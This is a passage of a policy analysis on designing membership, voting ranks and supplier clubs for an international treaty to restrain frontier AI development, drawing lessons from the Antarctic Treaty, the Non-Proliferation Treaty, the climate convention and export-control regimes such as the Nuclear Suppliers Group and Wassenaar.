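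Amodei's coalition of democracies has more reason to admit members by invitation. It is meant to keep its best chips from adversaries, so wrongly admitting a state could harm it more than making a friendly one wait. NATO's record suggests that a single member can delay a friendly applicant for a year or more even under an invitation rule. The coalition could reduce that risk by letting a large majority of members issue invitations, so that no single government could block one.

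## Giving states different ranks and voting rights

An obstructive state can do little harm inside a treaty if it has no vote, so founders who keep the voting to themselves can make it fairly easy for other states to join. In the Antarctic Treaty, the longest-running example, only 29 of the 58 parties take part in decisions.

### How the Antarctic Treaty divides its members

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. All of them had worked in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and they included both superpowers and the seven countries with territorial claims on the continent. The treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes, guarantees freedom of research and freezes the claims.

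Any UN member can accede to the Antarctic Treaty, but a vote is harder to get. Under Article IX, reproduced in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), a state that accedes may take part in decisions only while it is "conducting substantial scientific research activity there", such as by setting up a station or sending an expedition. Diplomats call this right consultative status. The twelve founders have it permanently, whatever research they do.

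Each consultative party has a veto, because a measure takes effect only when all of them approve it. Only consultative parties may send inspectors, who can enter any station in Antarctica, and only they have a right to the inspectors' reports. The other parties have to open their stations but can't inspect anyone else's. They also can't vote on ordinary amendments, but any of them that fails to ratify one within two years loses its membership.

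The Antarctic Treaty doesn't specify who decides whether a state's research is substantial. The consultative parties, which hold the votes, had to settle this in 1977, when Poland, which had acceded in 1961, applied for consultative status after building a station. According to *The law, politics and science in the Consultative Party acknowledgement process* (Shibata, 2024), Britain wanted the existing voters to admit applicants, while the United States wanted them only to acknowledge that an applicant had met the test. The consultative parties adopted the American wording but required all of them to agree, which gave each one a veto over what was supposed to be a finding of fact.

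### Pressure from states without a vote

At the start of 1983, only two newcomers, Poland and West Germany, had a vote. In September 1982, Malaysia's prime minister had complained to the UN General Assembly that rich countries were excluding small, developing ones from decisions about Antarctica. The Assembly debated the subject every year from 1983 to 1994, according to the United Nations (2025).

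Much of the argument was about minerals, because the consultative parties were negotiating rules for mining. In the UN General Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the Fiftieth Meeting* (1984), Malaysia's delegate objected that trustees can't appoint themselves or have a stake in the property. He also asked why any state would join a treaty that gave it no say. Antigua and Barbuda wanted to keep the treaty but create an authority under it that would seat representatives of every region alongside the consultative parties.

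The consultative parties kept control but made some concessions. From 1983 they let the other parties attend their meetings and speak. They also relaxed the research test for influential developing countries, as Pannatier (1994) shows in *Acquisition of consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty*. They had previously expected applicants to have a permanent station, but in September 1983 they gave Brazil and India a vote without one. India had acceded to the treaty only 24 days earlier. China got its vote in 1985, and by the end of 1990 there were 26 consultative parties.

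These admissions made the group far more representative by population. The Antarctican Society's *Characteristics of the Antarctic Treaty Nations* found that the consultative parties accounted for 55% of the world's population in 2021. Without China and India, the figure would have been 20%.

It is hard to tell how much of this growth came from the pressure at the UN, because the prospect of mining also gave governments a reason to want a vote before anyone set the rules. The consultative parties agreed to ban mining in 1991, and only Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic have gained a vote since. Malaysia acceded in 2011 and still has no vote. But most countries with large polar programmes already had a vote by 1991, so the ban may not explain the slowdown.

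Outside pressure never removed a founding member of the Antarctic Treaty. In December 1988 the UN General Assembly appealed to the consultative parties to exclude apartheid South Africa from their meetings. The Assembly's *Question of Antarctica* (1988) records 111 votes in favour, none against and ten abstentions. But South Africa had signed the treaty in 1959, and it kept its seat.

### Why applicants now fail

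No state has gained consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty since 2014. Hughes, Gray and Ager (2024), in *Attainment of consultative status by parties to the Antarctic Treaty*, found that the very low research output that sufficed more than 20 years ago no longer appears to be enough. Venezuela, Belarus and Canada had applied repeatedly without success.

At the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, Canada and Belarus again failed to gain consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty, and Türkiye failed too, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026) describes how the Canadian and Belarusian applications became linked. Ukraine, a consultative party, opposes giving a vote to Belarus, which supported Russia's invasion. Russia and China then questioned whether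 Canada had done enough research. Türkiye seemed to come close in private negotiations, according to the Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg*.

The official report of the 2024 meeting cited "current political circumstances" as a reason for not accepting Belarus. Shibata thinks the legal case for such a refusal is extremely tenuous, because Article IX entitles a state to take part once it meets the scientific test. He worries that members could use the same argument against any applicant accused of breaching the UN Charter.

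Russia's stated objection is that Canada has no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure or fully developed national programme. Canada's published research is a good answer to this. *Demonstration of “substantial research activity” to acquire consultative status* (2016) found that Canada, Denmark and Switzerland had reasonable grounds to claim as much research activity as some existing consultative parties, even without stations. The number of beds at a country's stations was a poor guide to its research output, which ranged from 0.3 to 41 papers per bed over five years. The Netherlands got its vote in 1990 without a station of its own.

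Existing voters don't face the same scrutiny. Newcomers are supposed to keep up their research after gaining a vote, but the treaty has no procedure for checking that they do. Under the consensus rule, a state that had stopped its research could also block any finding against it.

### Observers, associates and adherents

Other organisations offer lesser ranks with fewer duties than an Antarctic party takes on.

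| Rank | What the state takes on | What it receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-voting party, Antarctic Treaty | All the treaty's duties, including inspection | A seat and a voice at meetings, but no vote |
| Observer, WTO | A commitment to start entry talks within five years | Access to most meetings, but no vote |
| Observer, Arctic Council | Respect for the Arctic states' rights in the region | Access to meetings and working groups, but no vote |
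| Associate, CERN | Part of a full member's financial contribution | Some jobs and contracts, but no vote |
| Adherent, Missile Technology Control Regime | The members' export rules | Briefings on the rules, but no vote |

The WTO treats observer status as a step towards membership, though a slow one. Algeria, for example, has been negotiating since 1987. The Arctic Council's 13 observer states, including China, can never become members because membership is limited to the eight states with Arctic territory. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has some associate members that are preparing for full membership, as Serbia did for seven years before becoming a full member, and others that are not candidates, such as India and Pakistan.

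The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) extends its rules beyond its members through non-member states called adherents. The G7 countries founded it in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles and their parts. It is an informal group with no treaty. Its members apply a common policy to a common list of items, and the MTCR encourages all other countries to do the same. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* lists 35 members and four recognised adherents: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. Another four states, including Israel, adhere less formally. Recognised adherents are expected to follow the members' changes to the list, though they have no vote on them.

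Adherence doesn't reliably lead to membership. The US government report *Missile Technology* (2001) named Israel, Romania and South Korea as adherents. South Korea became a member that year, but Israel and Romania still haven't.

India promised to follow the rules in 2005 as part of a nuclear deal with the United States, but it did not become a member until eleven years later. It applied in 2015, but Italy reportedly blocked the application that October during a dispute over two Italian marines accused of killing Indian fishermen. The second marine went home in May 2016, and India joined in June.

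China had promised Washington in the early 1990s that it would follow the guidelines. It introduced missile export controls in 2002 and applied for membership in 2004. The members didn't accept it, mainly because the United States and others doubted that Beijing controlled its companies' sales. American support clearly helped India, but India also had a better export record, so the two cases don't show how much the support mattered. China is still not a member, and India can now help keep it out because the members decide by consensus.

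Adherence might suit Taiwan in an AI treaty, because an adherent makes its own declaration and nobody has to settle whether Taiwan is a state. But the MTCR doesn't inspect its adherents, and a halt that depended on tracking every new chip would need inspectors in Taiwan's factories as well as a declaration.

### What could earn a vote in an AI treaty

The Antarctic founders wanted more research on the continent, so their test encouraged something useful even when they applied it unevenly. Its worst side effect was too many stations, and Pannatier notes that the easily reached South Shetland Islands became overcrowded. The consultative parties turned down Ecuador in October 1989, but it opened a station the following March and had its vote by November.

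If a treaty to restrain AI gave states votes based on capability, it would encourage the activity it restricts. A government that wanted a vote would have to train a frontier model, either before the treaty took effect or while still outside it. As training methods improved, matching today's models would take fewer chips each year, so qualifying would soon be easy. Copying the Antarctic rule, under which a state keeps its vote only while it continues the qualifying activity, would be worse, because a state that complied by stopping frontier training would lose its vote. Drafters could remove the incentive to build by basing ranks on states' capabilities at a past date, but the ranks would then be permanent.

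A treaty could instead give states votes for hosting inspections. If votes depended on the number of chips under inspection, countries would still have a reason to build data centres. If a state earned a vote by opening all its large clusters to inspectors, nearly every small state would qualify, since most have few or none. Inspection therefore works better as a condition for keeping a vote. A member that turned inspectors away would lose its vote until it let them in.

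A test based on the chip supply would identify states whose cooperation the treaty can't easily replace, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Few others could qualify quickly, given how far Huawei is behind Nvidia. Over decades, however, the test would reward countries for building chip industries, which would give inspectors more factories to watch. Naming the supplier states in the treaty would avoid this. Taiwan has the strongest claim, but China would almost certainly refuse to let it vote.

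Voting rights could depend on how much a state spends on verification, which is easy to measure and useful to the treaty, but rich countries could then buy control. At the International Monetary Fund, where votes depend mainly on each member's financial quota, the United States has about 16.5% of the votes and can block any decision that needs 85%. An AI treaty could instead give one vote to every member that contributed a fixed share of its national income. At 0.01%, the United States would pay about $3 billion a year, and a country with an income of $30 billion would pay $3 million. Poorer members could provide inspectors or verification research instead of money. Verification research is the closest equivalent to Antarctic science, because the treaty needs it and it gives a state relevant expertise.

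A contribution of this kind looks like the best test for whether a state gets an ordinary vote. The treaty's technical body should apply the test by checking the accounts. If existing voters had to agree on each applicant, a state could meet the test and still wait for years, as Canada has.

### MIRI's Executive Council

Scher and colleagues would give ordinary members much less power than this. Because the Executive Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could block a new council member, and the two would choose which other states to consult. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects the two countries' actual power over AI.

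The case for a small council is strong if every member has a veto. Suppose each member independently approves 90% of sensible proposals. A council of two would pass 81% of them, a council of nine 39%, and a body of 29 only 5%. Governments don't vote independently, but the Antarctic record also shows that consensus can stall a large group. At the Hiroshima meeting, an overwhelming majority wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species, but the meeting settled for weaker steps.

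The main danger of a council of two is that the two governments might agree to loosen the rules for themselves. If both wanted larger models, they could raise the compute limit even if the other members objected. Those members would already have put their own chips under supervision, and the draft's exit terms would make it hard for them to leave.

A council can add members without adding vetoes. The founders could add seven seats: one each for the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and four for representatives of regions, much as Antigua and Barbuda proposed for Antarctica. The United States and China could still tighten the limits by themselves, but loosening them would also require the votes of four of the seven. This extra condition would block a proposal only when most of the seven objected. If each of the nine members approved 90% of sensible proposals, it would reduce the share that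 passed by less than one percentage point.

The seven should also receive the verification reports and be able to send inspectors to American and Chinese data centres. The Antarctic Treaty's non-voting parties manage without inspection rights because a hidden breach of that treaty would seldom endanger them. In an AI halt, a government that gave up its own programme would need good evidence that the superpowers had stopped too.

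The treaty should name the three supplier states and set out how each region chooses its representative. If it left new seats to the council, the United States and China could block each other's candidates, as happened with Canada and Belarus. The three suppliers are all American allies, so China would probably demand some balance in the regional seats. The two governments could strike that bargain more easily before the treaty took effect, while each still needed the other's signature.

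## Fixing ranks by a cut-off date

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides states into two ranks by a cut-off date that had already passed. Article IX(3), reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. The treaty lets them keep their weapons, but they must not help others get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear industry. Any state may join at any time, but one that had not exploded a device before the cut-off can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

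### Why the negotiators chose a past date

The United States and the Soviet Union, which co-chaired the disarmament talks in Geneva, put the definition in their joint draft of 24 August 1967, almost eight months after the date it contained. *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999) attributes the date to a worry that a state could otherwise build a weapon after the treaty took effect and move into the privileged class. The definition stayed the same in the final text.

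The US State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* justified the cut-off date by reference to a UN resolution of late 1966, which urged states to do nothing to spread nuclear weapons while the talks continued. The UN General Assembly's *Renunciation by States of actions hampering the conclusion of an agreement* (1966) records a vote of 110 to one, so governments had fair warning. But any date between China's first test in October 1964 and the 1967 draft would have produced the same five nuclear-weapon states. China qualified without taking part in the negotiations, as Kumar notes in a study of India's decision to reject the treaty.

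A future date would instead have given India a reason to test quickly. If the negotiators had announced in August 1967 that the line would fall on the day the treaty took effect, which turned out to be 5 March 1970, India would have had two and a half years to test. *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010) reports that Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme, told Prime Minister Nehru in 1960 that a bomb would take about a year. Bhabha was probably too optimistic, since India's first test came only in 1974, but a deadline would have been a strong argument for a crash programme. Kumar asks why India didn't test before 1967, and part of the answer must be that nobody knew the date would matter until it had passed.

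### What the line did

Weiss thinks India's position was "probably set in concrete" once it was clear that the treaty would recognise China and not India. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962. IDSA's *NPT@50*, which draws on Indian government files, puts more weight on India's wish to keep the nuclear option open. It also finds that India had decided to refuse before the superpowers presented their joint draft of March 1968. The timing fits both accounts, because the definition had been in the draft since August 1967. But a government that wanted to keep that option would have refused any treaty that ruled it out, so the date itself may have mattered less than Weiss suggests.

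Pakistan and Israel also stayed out. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, other governments declared in a joint statement, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that the tests did not change the treaty's definition. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* notes that all three countries could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would require them to disarm. Moving the date would be about as hard, because an amendment needs a majority of the 190 parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Even then, it would bind only the parties that ratified it.

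One country, South Africa, joined the treaty after giving up its weapons. It secretly built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, dismantled them, and joined in 1991 with the same rank as a state that had never built any. The cut-off date helped again when the Soviet Union broke up, leaving thousands of warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. All three joined as non-nuclear-weapon states. American money and Russian control of the launch codes were major reasons, but the date also meant that nobody had to negotiate over whether the treaty now recognised eight nuclear powers.

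France and China qualified as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, but they acceded only in 1992, 22 years after it took effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*.

It is harder to tell how many states the cut-off date discouraged from building weapons. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) reports that intelligence had warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to go nuclear, and that only five more did, including South Africa. It leaves open how much of this the treaty achieved, which seems right, since American security guarantees also gave several allies less reason to build a bomb. A determined state could still build weapons without the rank. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006, though Finke notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal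 as legitimate. India gained one of the benefits of membership without joining when the main nuclear exporters agreed in 2008 to trade with it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

### The price of a permanent line

States without nuclear weapons resented their lower rank from the start. In 1968 American intelligence reported strong unhappiness in Italy over "second-class status", according to the National Security Archive. Italy had proposed in 1965 that these states renounce nuclear weapons only for a set period, while the nuclear powers negotiated on disarmament. In 1966 Adrian Fisher, the deputy head of the US arms control agency, suggested that the whole treaty last five or ten years unless a conference renewed it. According to Timerbaev, Fisher reasoned that West Germany would find this easier to accept than renouncing the bomb for ever.

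Both superpowers wanted a permanent treaty but compromised on a conference after 25 years, which could extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995, after the five had reaffirmed their promise to seek disarmament, the conference extended it indefinitely. The other parties gave up their best leverage, but using it would have been dangerous. If the treaty had lapsed, the five would have lost their recognised status, and the other parties would have been free to build nuclear weapons.

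Three review conferences in a row have since ended without an agreed text, most recently in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The direct causes were disputes over a Middle Eastern weapons-free zone in 2015, a Ukrainian power plant in 2022 and Iran in 2026, rather than the two classes themselves. But Iran complained that two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, had attacked its inspected facilities, and by November Iranian MPs were debating withdrawal, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). A cut-off date can settle which class a state belongs to, but it gives states in the lower class no reason to stay.

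### A frozen list of duties

The 1992 climate convention also sorted states by their status at one point in time, but its lists impose duties instead of granting privileges. Annex I lists the 24 countries that then belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, along with Russia and other formerly communist countries in Europe. Annex II lists only the OECD countries, which must help pay for poorer countries' climate efforts. The Kyoto Protocol later set emission targets only for Annex I countries.

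The lists have mostly stayed the same as economies have changed. South Korea joined the OECD in 1996 but stayed off both lists. Singapore and Qatar are also on neither list, though they are now richer per head than most of Annex I. China's share of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose from about 12% in 1992 to nearly a third. The parties can add a country only with its approval, and few countries have volunteered. Malta and Cyprus asked to join Annex I after entering the EU, while Turkey spent years getting itself removed from Annex II.

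The lists also kept the United States, the most important prospective member, from ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set limits for rich countries without new commitments from developing ones. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments dropped the lists and let every party set its own target, though the old division still comes up, mainly in arguments about money.

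An AI treaty might need both a list of states with privileges, such as council seats, and a list of states with duties, such as paying for inspections. States would fight to get onto the first list and stay off the second. The duties are easier to assign, because the treaty can tie payments to each year's national income instead of listing who must pay.

### Who would qualify for an AI class

Frontier AI capability has no test as clear as whether a country had set off a nuclear explosion before the cut-off date. The table applies two possible tests, each at two dates a year apart, using Epoch AI's estimates. One is 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The other is a score of 150 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which was about the best in the world in late 2025.

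| Test | States that pass at the first date | States that pass a year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model trained with 10^25 FLOP | 1 January 2024: United States | 1 January 2025: United States, China, France |
| A model that scores 150 on the index | 1 December 2025: United States | 1 December 2026: United States, China, possibly France |

Either of the earlier dates would leave China out, so Beijing would never accept it. The negotiators would have to decide who should be in the top class and then find a date that gives that result. With only two frontier states, negotiators could name both in the treaty instead, so a date would mainly help by making the choice look like a rule.

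The results are also fragile. China passes the compute test in 2024 only on rough estimates for models whose developers publish little. DeepSeek-R1 would have failed it, even though it scored almost as high as Grok 3, which would have passed easily. France's place in 2026 depends on whether Mistral has improved as fast as the frontier since May 2025, when its best model scored about 135. If it has, its best model would now score about 157, close enough to 150 that the choice of benchmarks could permanently decide France's rank.

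A lower compute threshold would put less expected countries on the list. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Apertus, a public model that Swiss research institutions released in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have made Switzerland a frontier state on 1 January 2026, though not a year earlier. A government could also pass any compute test by wasting operations on a useless model.

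### The rush before an announced date

Announcing a future cut-off date would set off the training runs that the treaty was meant to prevent. Suppose the founders announced on 1 January that any state with a model as good as Grok 4 by 31 December would belong to the top class. At the fastest construction pace that Finke cites, a government with $3.1 billion for chips could build a data centre in four months and repeat Grok 4's training run in about two more, so it might qualify by July. Germany could do the run on its existing Jupiter supercomputer in a little over eight months.

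Announcing a cut-off date in advance is safe only if the notice is shorter than the time a newcomer needs to qualify. A state starting from an empty site needs about six months, and one with a very large cluster needs two months or less. Treaty negotiations take longer than this. The NPT took ten months to go from joint draft to signature, even though the superpowers already agreed on most of it.

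The date should therefore be in the past when anyone first proposes it. It should also come before the talks, because governments might still rush if they expected talks to produce a cut-off. The NPT's negotiators could point to the UN's appeal as a warning. AI has had no equivalent, since the September 2026 call was for states to explore a new institution, not to stop building. The United States and China could supply both the appeal and the date if they used a joint declaration, the first step in MIRI's staged plan, to ask other states not to start frontier programmes.

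### A past date, a rolling test or a class that expires

A rolling test would rank states by their current capability. It would avoid the climate convention's problem of outdated lists but have the same flaw as a copy of the Antarctic rule, and during a halt it would reward the states that cheated most successfully.

| Design | Reason to build for rank | What happens when another state catches up |
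| --- | --- | --- |
| Past date, permanent | None after the date | It joins at the lower rank or stays out |
| Rolling test | Constant | It moves up |
| Past date, class expires | None, if renewal ignores capability | It joins at the lower rank, which ends on a known day |

For a halt, giving some states a special status that expires looks like the best option. A term of about four years would end around the time when better training methods could let many more states do frontier work. What happens when the term ends matters more than its exact length. Finke warns that if a whole agreement has a fixed end date, developers who expect no renewal can spend the final months preparing to race. Only the ranks should therefore expire, while the limits and inspections continue. This would also avoid the problem that parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty faced in 1995, when they could not put an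 end date on the five nuclear-weapon states' status without putting one on the ban.

After the term, the founders would have to earn their votes as other members do, by paying for verification. The United States and China could easily afford that, but they would lose their special vetoes, and both might therefore refuse to sign. The other states' best argument is that either superpower could still block the halt by leaving it, so each would give up less than it seems.

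The treaty also needs a way in for a state that reaches the frontier after the cut-off date. The NPT asks a state that built nuclear weapons after its own cut-off to disarm, and inspectors could check South Africa's claim that it had by comparing its uranium with its production records. Nobody could make the same check on a trained model, because a copy fits on a few hard drives. The entry terms should therefore require a latecomer to stop training and put its chips under inspection, which inspectors can verify, rather than to prove that it has deleted every copy of its model.

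## Admitting rivals to a club of suppliers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires international inspection of the nuclear material and equipment that its parties export, but leaves them free to sell the technology for making plutonium. In May 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. The main exporters responded by forming a club, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions.

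An AI treaty would need a similar club of suppliers for chips and the machines that make them, and its founders would have to decide whether to let rivals in. A rival that joins accepts the rules and can warn the other members about suspicious buyers. But supplier clubs normally decide by consensus, so the rival can also block any change it dislikes.

### Seven suppliers in London

Exporters that belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty already had a working group, the Zangger Committee, which listed the goods that needed inspection. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and was not in the group. National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how Kissinger, then US secretary of state, chose a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states over a large public conference. He probably thought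 the small meeting would be easier to manage. He and his advisers assumed the Soviet Union should attend. It wasn't yet a major exporter, but it could become one, and it wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

France was harder to bring in. Its diplomats feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves and being pressed to accept policies they opposed. Japan and West Germany were unlikely to take part without France, so Kissinger promised that the group would decide everything by consensus. The seven founders (the United States, France, Japan, West Germany, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada) began meeting secretly in London in 1975.

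Canada wanted to sell only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. France refused, and because the group needed consensus, the guidelines it approved that autumn left the condition out. The International Atomic Energy Agency published the guidelines in 1978. By then the group had 15 members, but it stopped meeting that year, partly because members still disagreed about full-scope safeguards. It resumed only after the Gulf War revealed how much Iraq had bought for its secret weapons programme, and it adopted the condition in 1992, the year France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

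France's membership probably delayed the most important rule for years. A stricter group without France would still have been worse, because French companies could have sold whatever the other members refused to sell, and Japan and West Germany might have stayed out too.

### China's entry and India's long wait

The NSG had 48 members in 2025. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government issues its own export licences (Reitmann, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2025). When a member refuses a sale, it informs the others, and any member considering the same sale first consults the one that refused. This stops buyers from shopping around. Suppose five suppliers each refuse a suspicious order 80% of the time. If they decide independently, a buyer who tries all five has a 67% chance of success. If they all follow the first one's answer, the chance is 20%.

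China joined the NSG in 2004. Membership committed it to the 1992 rule requiring full-scope safeguards, but that rule exempted existing supply agreements. China claimed this exception to continue supplying reactors to Pakistan, which does not let inspectors into all its facilities. Other members objected that the document China cited was not a supply agreement. Russia had already used the same exception for sales to India, citing what critics called a mere framework for cooperation. The NSG does not verify whether members follow the guidelines, so the objections had little effect.

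In 2008 the United States asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from full-scope safeguards. India agreed to follow the group's guidelines, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities, and admit inspectors to the civilian ones. China could have blocked the exemption but let it pass. India applied for membership in 2016 and Pakistan applied a week later. China led the opposition to India, insisting that members should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the group has not agreed to admit either country.

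Supporters of India's application think its membership would strengthen efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. Reitmann reports three replies: India already follows the guidelines, one more member could make consensus harder, and the group's principles rule out a nuclear-armed state that has not joined the treaty. The first reply seems the strongest. An exemption has given India access to nuclear trade since 2008, so membership would mainly add a vote, which India could use to keep Pakistan out for good. The exemption also rewarded a country that had stayed outside the treaty. Still, offering outsiders trade in return for inspections, but no vote, is worth copying in an AI club.

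### From an embargo on Moscow to a club that includes it

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc, and soon applied it to China as well. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. COCOM had no treaty, but a member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to a target country.

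That veto worked only on sales that members knew about. In the early 1980s, for example, a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. But the veto did stop governments from openly approving sales that their allies considered dangerous.

After the Cold War, COCOM's members wanted trade with their former targets. The decision to open participation to Central European and former Soviet countries came in 1992, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the 17 members began negotiating a successor to COCOM in November 1993, as part of an effort to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology. They dissolved COCOM in March 1994 and agreed on the successor in December 1995, with Russia among the founders.

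The Wassenaar Arrangement started work in 1996 with 33 members and now has 42. Its members agree on lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but each member decides for itself whether to sell them. If a member approves a sale of certain sensitive goods that another refused in the previous three years, it is supposed to tell the others within 60 days. NSG members consult before such a sale, whereas Wassenaar members may hear about it only afterwards.

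| Group | Members | If one member objects | China's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCOM | 17 when it ended | The sale to a target country can't go ahead | Target |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 | The new rule or applicant fails, and existing sales continue | Member since 2004 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 | The new rule or applicant fails, and existing sales continue | Outside |

Several Western European governments would probably have ended the American veto over sales even if Russia had stayed out. They had resented it for years, and they had less reason to tolerate it once the Soviet Union was gone. Admitting Russia also made the veto harder to keep, because Russia would hardly have joined a body in which Washington could block its exports. The clearer disadvantage of admitting Russia appeared a quarter of a century later.

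### Consensus after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia belongs to the NSG, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the missile regime, but not to the fourth such group, the Australia Group, which controls materials for chemical and biological weapons. Only the Australia Group was able to adopt language strongly condemning Russia's 2022 full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The groups had resumed their normal meeting schedules by 2023, but the war continued to divide their members.

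The other members can't expel Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement because Russia would have to agree. An analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), a journal on export controls, found that Russia values its seat partly because it can ensure that the arrangement "is not directed against it" and veto proposals that would harm its interests. The members hold one plenary meeting a year, so a blocked proposal usually waits at least another year.

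Russia could veto new entries on the control lists, but it could not stop another member from refusing to sell it goods, including those already listed. In 2022 the European Union, the United States and ten like-minded states restricted exports to Russia through their own laws. They based the restrictions partly on the four groups' control lists, many of which Russia had itself approved.

For newer technologies, like-minded governments have worked around the veto. On 6 September 2024 the US Commerce Department introduced controls on items such as quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment, with a licence exemption for exports to countries that have equivalent controls. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counts eleven countries that had already adopted or announced such controls: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. The EU added similar items to its own list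 in 2025. Under the US rule, a country qualifies by changing its law, and no other participant can veto it. But the arrangement depends heavily on the US government, which alone judges whether a country's controls are equivalent.

Reitmann also reports that NSG members share less information as tensions grow, since few want to give sensitive details to a geopolitical competitor. This weakens the main argument for admitting a rival. In a crisis, the rival is likely to share fewer warnings about suspicious buyers, but it keeps its veto.

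### Who coordinates chip controls in 2026

The most important controls on AI chips are national rules that have never depended on the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on the machines in 2023 after talks with the US government. Each government can change its own rules without the others' consent.

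The United States has both loosened and tightened its export controls on advanced chips. In December 2025 it decided to allow some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official responsible for economic affairs, defended the decision by arguing that winning the AI race takes wide distribution as well as innovation. A later rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs American export controls, made the rules for remote access to advanced chips more like the rules for shipping them. A Dutch or Japanese minister whose country's companies lose Chinese sales could reasonably ask how long the American policy will last.

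Washington also leads a broader group, Pax Silica, which was launched in the same month as the Nvidia decision and aims to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven original signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India joined early in 2026, and the EU, Germany and the Netherlands had joined by the end of June. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. ITIF's figure of 25 signatories in August probably refers to the 24 countries and the EU.

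The group's legal basis is much weaker than its membership suggests. Its founding declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is written in phrases such as "we encourage" and "we seek", and has no rules on entry, voting or exit. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed the declaration is not legally binding. Critics cited by Bean find the group unfocused and question the absence of Canada and Mexico, though the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Canada as a guest when the group began.

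Ten participants went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to treat the security of AI supply chains as a shared responsibility. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The US State Department proposed five working groups, including one on protecting technology. But the declaration creates no common control list and no binding limits on exports to China (凤凰网, *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进*, 2026).

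The ten signatories did not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, both essential to the chip supply. The Dutch, German and Swedish governments and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, although some EU members worried that Washington's rules were too broad and could limit their freedom to regulate. Ten days after the signing, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still listed the signatories as the United States and nine others.

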